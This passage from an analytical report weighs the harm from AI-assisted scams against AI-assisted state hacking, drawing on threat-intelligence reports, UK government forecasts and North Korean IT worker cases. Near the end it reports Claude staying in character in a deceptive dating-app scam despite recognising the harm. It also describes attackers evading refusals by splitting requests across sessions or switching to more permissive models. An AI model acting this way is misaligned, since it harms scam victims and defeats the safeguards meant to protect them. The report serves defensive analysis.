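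By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had more examples of state-linked hackers using AI. Hackers linked to North Korea had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. A Chinese-linked group had used Google's Gemini model to help build software for managing a network of devices that probably hid the origin of its attacks. In Ukraine, Russian-linked malware contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code to disguise its purpose, such as 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one program.

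The suspected Chinese group that used AI agents targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Its agents recorded what they found, chose which tools to use next and checked for weaknesses with little human oversight. Google doesn't report that the group got into either target or stole anything. It also found that attackers, like other users, still most often used AI to do research and solve technical problems.

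The May report describes the first time Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one could bypass two-factor authentication on a web-based administration tool, but only with a valid login. The criminals behind it had planned to use it on a mass scale, and Google thinks that discovering the exploit may have stopped them.

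Google was confident that AI was involved because of the code's structure and content, which included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. The case also involved criminal intrusion rather than state hacking.

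By September 2026, the emphasis had shifted to agents, and Google subtitled its new report *From Prompting to Autonomy*. *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that attackers were using agents to automate stages of an attack and collect login details with less human direction. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) adds that both criminals and states were doing this.

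Google went further in November, writing in that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that agent-run activity had crossed "a significant threshold" and titling a shorter post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The post also promotes Google's AI security products, which is a reason to be careful with the headline. Still, Google and Anthropic see different parts of the problem, and both describe attackers handing more work to agents.

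### Government forecasts, recorded damage and tests

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and intense. It judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign only four months later. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the campaign didn't quite contradict the forecast, but it showed how little else they might need to do.

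In its November 2026 annual review, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The agency also expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by then. Both are forecasts, and ransomware attacks are usually carried out by criminals rather than states.

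The review records that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks between September 2025 and August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that organisations hadn't fixed. The review also cites an annual cost to UK organisations of £14.7 billion from malicious cyber activity, but this figure covers criminals as well as states and doesn't show how much involved AI.

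In one case in the review, Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. Constantin mentions no use of AI in the attack, so the case is evidence of Russia's willingness to cause disruption, but not of AI-assisted damage.

Earlier in 2026, UK cyber chief Horne warned that advanced AI was already enabling adversaries to find and exploit flaws at scale, according to The Record. In November he predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. But Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Software makers find many of these flaws themselves and then fix them.

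In June 2026 Britain and its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies expect AI mainly to intensify existing kinds of attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects faster attacks on a larger scale but little change in what hostile actors want.

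Much of the urgency about state hacking comes from tests of AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had shortened to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two later models exceeded both trends. AISI calls such tests an imperfect measure of real-world impact. A model in a test doesn't need to choose a useful target, avoid an alert security team or turn stolen files into an advantage for a government.

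The NCSC's latest update, from December 2026, treats the progress as a reason to act now. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Haigh argues that the progress changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. That is a good reason to prepare for worse attacks, but it isn't evidence that state hackers have already done more damage than scammers. Evidence of present harm has to come from actual intrusions, and GTG-20006 is the clearest public example so far.

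## Where the two sides part: AI's share of the damage, harm without a price, and the use of defence

The Russian-linked group used AI at every stage and stole things of lasting value, but that doesn't show how much it would have stolen without AI. The evidence on scams has the same gap. Two people could accept every case so far and still rank the two problems differently, depending on how much damage they attribute to AI, how they value secrets and distress, and what they count as fraud. They could also agree on the ranking but still disagree about where to spend money.

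### How much of the damage AI causes

Attributable harm is the part of the damage that would not have happened without AI. For fraud, the formula is:

attributable harm = total loss × share of loss in which AI was used × fraction of that loss that would not have occurred without AI

The FBI's figure for cyber-enabled fraud losses in 2025 is $17.7 billion. Suppose, using two invented inputs, that scams using AI accounted for 25% of those losses, or $4.425 billion, and took 20% more than they would have without it. Without AI, they would have taken $4.425 billion ÷ 1.2, or about $3.69 billion, so the attributable harm is the difference, about $0.74 billion. The last fraction in the formula is therefore 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, because the $4.425 billion already includes the extra takings.

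Other inputs give very different answers:

| Share of losses involving AI | AI raises takings by 5% | By 20% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.04 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 25% | $0.21 billion | $0.74 billion | $2.21 billion |
| 75% | $0.63 billion | $2.21 billion | $6.64 billion |

The largest result is more than 150 times the smallest. The interviews with scam-compound insiders suggest a high share of AI use, at least in scam compounds, but provide little evidence of how much extra money AI brings in. The FBI's $893 million doesn't help much either. Even if every complaint behind that total correctly identified AI use, only about $149 million would be attributable to AI if it raised takings by 20%.

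A scammer who replaces a translator with a chatbot saves money, but the victim loses the same amount. AI adds to the damage in that case only if the savings pay for more scams. Gangs also compete for victims. If an AI-run scam empties someone's account a week before another gang would have, AI has changed which gang gets the money but hardly changed the total loss.

A scam compound's own financial records would be the best evidence of how much AI adds to its takings. Investigators could compare takings per worker before and after one team adopted AI, and check them against those of a team that hadn't. When an AI company bans a scam network whose cryptocurrency accounts are known, investigators could also check whether payments into those accounts fall, and for how long.

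The same question applies to espionage. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign measures AI's share of the labour, not how much extra harm it made possible. AI added almost no harm if the group's own staff would otherwise have broken into the same organisations and taken the same files, but it caused most of the damage if they would have had time for only one of those break-ins. AI can also add harm by speeding up a theft that would have happened anyway, because a spy who reads a ministry's mail in March instead of September gains six months.

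Some evidence shows hackers producing more with AI. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 decoy documents that a North Korean group had made in August and September 2026, with dozens created within minutes of each other. That is much faster than a person could write them, but we can't tell from this how many more people opened them or what the group stole as a result. Security firms that investigate break-ins could get closer to an answer by comparing a group's victims per month, and its time from entry to theft, before and after it started using AI.

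### Putting a price on secrets and distress

Analysts can estimate the cost of espionage in several ways, each of which measures something different. For the stolen drone vision software, an analyst could add up the maker's bills for investigators and lawyers, estimate its lost sales, or work out what a rival saved by not developing the product itself. A defence ministry would care more about the cost of redesigning the drone, or of losing drones to an enemy that had learned how to defeat them.

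Clean-up costs are the easiest of these to collect, but they can leave out the main damage. The Justice Department's April 2026 press release, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, describes a North Korean worker scheme that cost US companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damages. One of the people involved took export-controlled technical data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The department puts no separate value on that data.

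An estimate of the wider damage has to include the chance that someone uses the stolen material. Suppose a stolen design has a 5% chance of helping an enemy defeat a system that would cost $2 billion to replace. The expected loss is $100 million. At 1% it would be $20 million, and at 20% it would be $400 million. Outsiders usually have no good way to tell which of these probabilities is most realistic. Later evidence could narrow the range, for example if Ukrainian engineers found the stolen design copied in a captured Russian drone.

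State hackers sometimes steal things with a market price. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that North Korean hackers took at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion, mostly from Bybit, in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure is a cautious minimum because the team, a group of 11 countries that tracks sanctions violations, counted only thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. This method is reasonable for stolen money but can't be used for a copied mailbox, and the totals don't show how much of the theft depended on AI.

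Financial losses also leave out much of the harm from fraud. Losing $20,000 can ruin a pensioner and barely trouble a large firm, and a romance scam also takes away a relationship the victim believed in. Economists can put a monetary value on distress, as governments do with health when they decide which medicines to buy. In another invented example, if 100,000 victims each lost the equivalent of a tenth of a year of healthy life, and a government valued a healthy year at $100,000, the distress would add $1 billion to the harm. Surveys that followed victims for several years could replace those guesses with measurements.

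Forced labour in scam compounds is harder to include in the comparison, partly because AI could either reduce or increase it. Cheaper automation might reduce the demand for trafficked workers while increasing the number of people who lose money. Or it might make each worker more profitable and give syndicates a reason to hold more of them.

The ranking also depends on whose harm counts. A US agency responsible only for Americans would give little weight to trafficked workers in Cambodia or to the 300,000 identity records stolen in North Africa. Better data can't settle whose harm should count, or how many lost pensions are as bad as one compromised weapon.

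### How the North Korean IT worker scheme works

The North Korean IT worker scheme is hard to classify because the same person may lie to get a job, do the job well for months and then steal from the employer. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for these workers, describes how they begin by stealing or renting someone's identity. They use a face-swapping tool to put their own photos on the stolen documents, and build up fake profiles on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. In October 2024, Microsoft found a public online folder with their photos and CVs, instructions for identity theft, and a sheet tracking work done and payments received.

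Microsoft reports that the workers have used AI tools to create false identities, asking for lists of names from a particular culture and matching email formats. They have also had the tools summarise the skills in job advertisements so that they could tailor each application. In interviews, some use voice-changing software to hide their accents. Microsoft noted earlier that live voice and video fakes might eventually let workers do interviews without stand-ins.

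Once hired, they use AI much as other office workers do, to translate messages, draft replies to colleagues, answer technical questions and write code. It also helps one person keep a consistent tone across several false identities. Some employers told Microsoft that these workers were among their most talented staff.

The scheme still needs people abroad. An accomplice receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to be in the right country. A house or flat with many such machines is called a laptop farm. Accomplices may also open bank accounts, attend meetings or take drug tests.

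AI has not removed the need for cheap human labour among North Koreans who take jobs with Western companies, just as it has not in the scam compounds. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI has found some of these workers paying freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work.

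Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. The company ranks Jasper Sleet at the top of its four-stage scale, where AI is part of the whole workflow, but IntelFusions notes that Microsoft still considers the North Korean operations human-directed.

### Revenue, court cases and theft by insiders

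The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts revenue from North Korea's IT worker scheme at nearly $800 million in 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at $350 million to $800 million a year.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites the sanctions monitors' estimate that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. Even at $10,000 a month, it would take more than 6,600 workers to earn the upper figure of $800 million in a year. The monitors count 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China, where they say the overwhelming majority are based, and 1,500 people at that rate would earn $180 million. Workers inside North Korea and a few very high earners could fill some of the gap, since the Justice Department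 says individuals have made up to $300,000 a year. But the gap is large enough that the $800 million figure should be treated with caution.

Court cases document much smaller sums:

- In the case that included the defence contractor, the scheme placed workers at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. It used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and earned North Korea more than $5 million. Two US organisers received prison sentences of nine years and just under eight years.
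- In separate cases, two laptop-farm hosts received 18 months each. The Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth such hosts sentenced in five months.
- In October 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies since 2019. Federal agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas the month before and seized 187 laptops and other devices, though Greig could not establish whether the two operations were connected.

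These cases show that the scheme was running before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI cannot account for all of its revenue. They can't confirm or refute the national estimates, because they cover only the networks that prosecutors caught.

Some workers steal source code or trade secrets while they still have access. Others threaten to publish company data unless the employer pays. The FBI also reports threats of violence, and accomplices have gone to companies in person to intimidate them.

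A few workers have used their positions to steal cryptocurrency. In March 2024, a developer at the online game Munchables, probably a North Korean, helped steal about 17,400 ether, then worth $62.5 million. The thieves had trouble moving it because some services that could transfer the coins to other networks allowed only three at a time, which would have meant about 5,800 transfers, and the network's own service imposed a 14-day wait. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, they cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest within about a day.

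### Fraud, state activity or both?

38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, uses the Munchables theft to argue against treating all the country's IT workers as part of the state's hacking force. The thieves knew how to write code for the game's network but not how to launder money, which suggests they were developers rather than a trained hacking unit. 38 North also criticises the sanctions monitors for leaving it unclear whether the workers' main job is to earn wages or they increasingly combine that with theft.

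US prosecutors use both descriptions. They charge the American accomplices with wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. But a US attorney quoted by the Justice Department (2026) said the Texas investigation was "about far more than fraud", because a hostile government was getting inside American companies. Another Justice Department announcement describes IT worker fraud and cryptocurrency hacking as two ways of paying for North Korea's weapons.

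Whether the scheme counts as fraud or state activity can change the comparison a good deal. If all its revenue counted as fraud, the $350–800 million would equal only 2–5% of the FBI's $17.7 billion, but 39–90% of the $893 million in complaints that mention AI. If it counted as state activity, adding it to the $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency would give between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for 2024. These comparisons are rough because the FBI's figures cover complaints in 2025 and the North Korean figures cover the whole world.

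But the wages aren't a loss in the way that stolen savings are. A company that pays $8,000 for a month of good programming gets something for its money, even if it unknowingly broke sanctions. Its losses are clean-up costs, stolen data and the risk of extortion. The larger harm may be what North Korea buys with the wages, which counts as harm done by the state.

It therefore makes more sense to sort the scheme by what each worker did. Getting a salary under a false name is fraud, while going into files without authorisation to take defence data for North Korea is state hacking, even if the worker has a company login. The same scheme can appear on both sides, as long as no dollar is counted twice. Seized messages showing whether managers in Pyongyang ordered workers to steal particular data would help classify the cases in between.

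### Where more defence would help most

The best place to spend the next dollar is wherever it would prevent the most damage. That isn't necessarily the larger harm, because a smaller problem may be much easier to reduce.

Safeguards built into AI models work best when a request looks harmful on its own. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary roleplay or companion app. No single conversation showed the deception or the charges, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

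Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. Those safeguards could explain the lack of cases, but so could missed detection or limited access, since Mythos is closed to the general public. The finding also doesn't show that safeguards stop hackers better than scammers, because the dating-app studio didn't use those models either.

Hackers can make their requests look ordinary too. When an Iranian user asked Claude for help with malware and password-stealing pages, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks across several sessions. Users can also switch models. In a case involving biological research, a platform automatically sent a more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse.

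Some AI companies tie their strongest safeguards to dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws. That approach suits hacking better than fraud, because a romance scam needs only friendly conversation. Monitoring for patterns across accounts could help against both. Many of the operations Anthropic disrupted, including the dating apps, reached Claude through China-based resellers that rotate large numbers of accounts. Action against these resellers would therefore affect both scammers and spies.

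Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can stop a scam without knowing whether AI wrote the messages, because the victim still has to send the money. They can delay an unusual payment, warn the customer or freeze the receiving account. Making banks refund victims moves the loss from the customer to the bank, and reduces fraud only if it pushes banks to block more payments.

App stores can act earlier, but the dating-app studio had prepared for them by building in a screen that appeared only during store review. It also varied the code across more than 20 versions to hide that they were related. None of these controls would stop a spy from copying a ministry's mail.

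Police can go after the people a scheme depends on. Laptop farms are a good target because they must be in the country where the workers claim to live, so police there can search them. But US agents raided nearly 30 in 2025, and the North Koreans have since widened the range of services they buy from Americans. Arrests are much harder when the organisers are abroad. Eight people indicted in the case that led to a nine-year sentence were still at large in April 2026.

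Basic network security measures, such as fixing known flaws and requiring a second proof of identity at login, help against spies and criminal intruders whether or not they use AI. A comparison limited to state hacking therefore understates their benefits. But they do very little for someone persuaded to send their savings to a fake trading platform.

Identity checks protect against some fraud and some state hacking. Microsoft advises employers to see candidates on camera several times, have them hold up their identity documents, and require notarised proof of identity. It also recommends watching for payroll changes from suspicious internet addresses and for "impossible travel", when a new employee seems to log in from two distant countries within hours. Banks can use similar checks to find accounts opened under stolen identities to receive scam payments. The checks can also flag honest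 people who travel or use privacy software. Microsoft sells several of the monitoring tools it recommends.

Trials would be a better guide to where the next dollar should go than total spending on fraud and cybersecurity, which combines different threats. A hospital's security budget protects it from ransomware as well as spies, and a bank's fraud team deals with stolen cards as well as scams. The Ontario regulator tested its browser warning in a simulation, and a bank could similarly test payment delays by applying them to randomly chosen customers and measuring actual losses. Governments could introduce new network protections in some ministries before others and compare the break-ins, though they would have to search equally hard for intruders in both groups.
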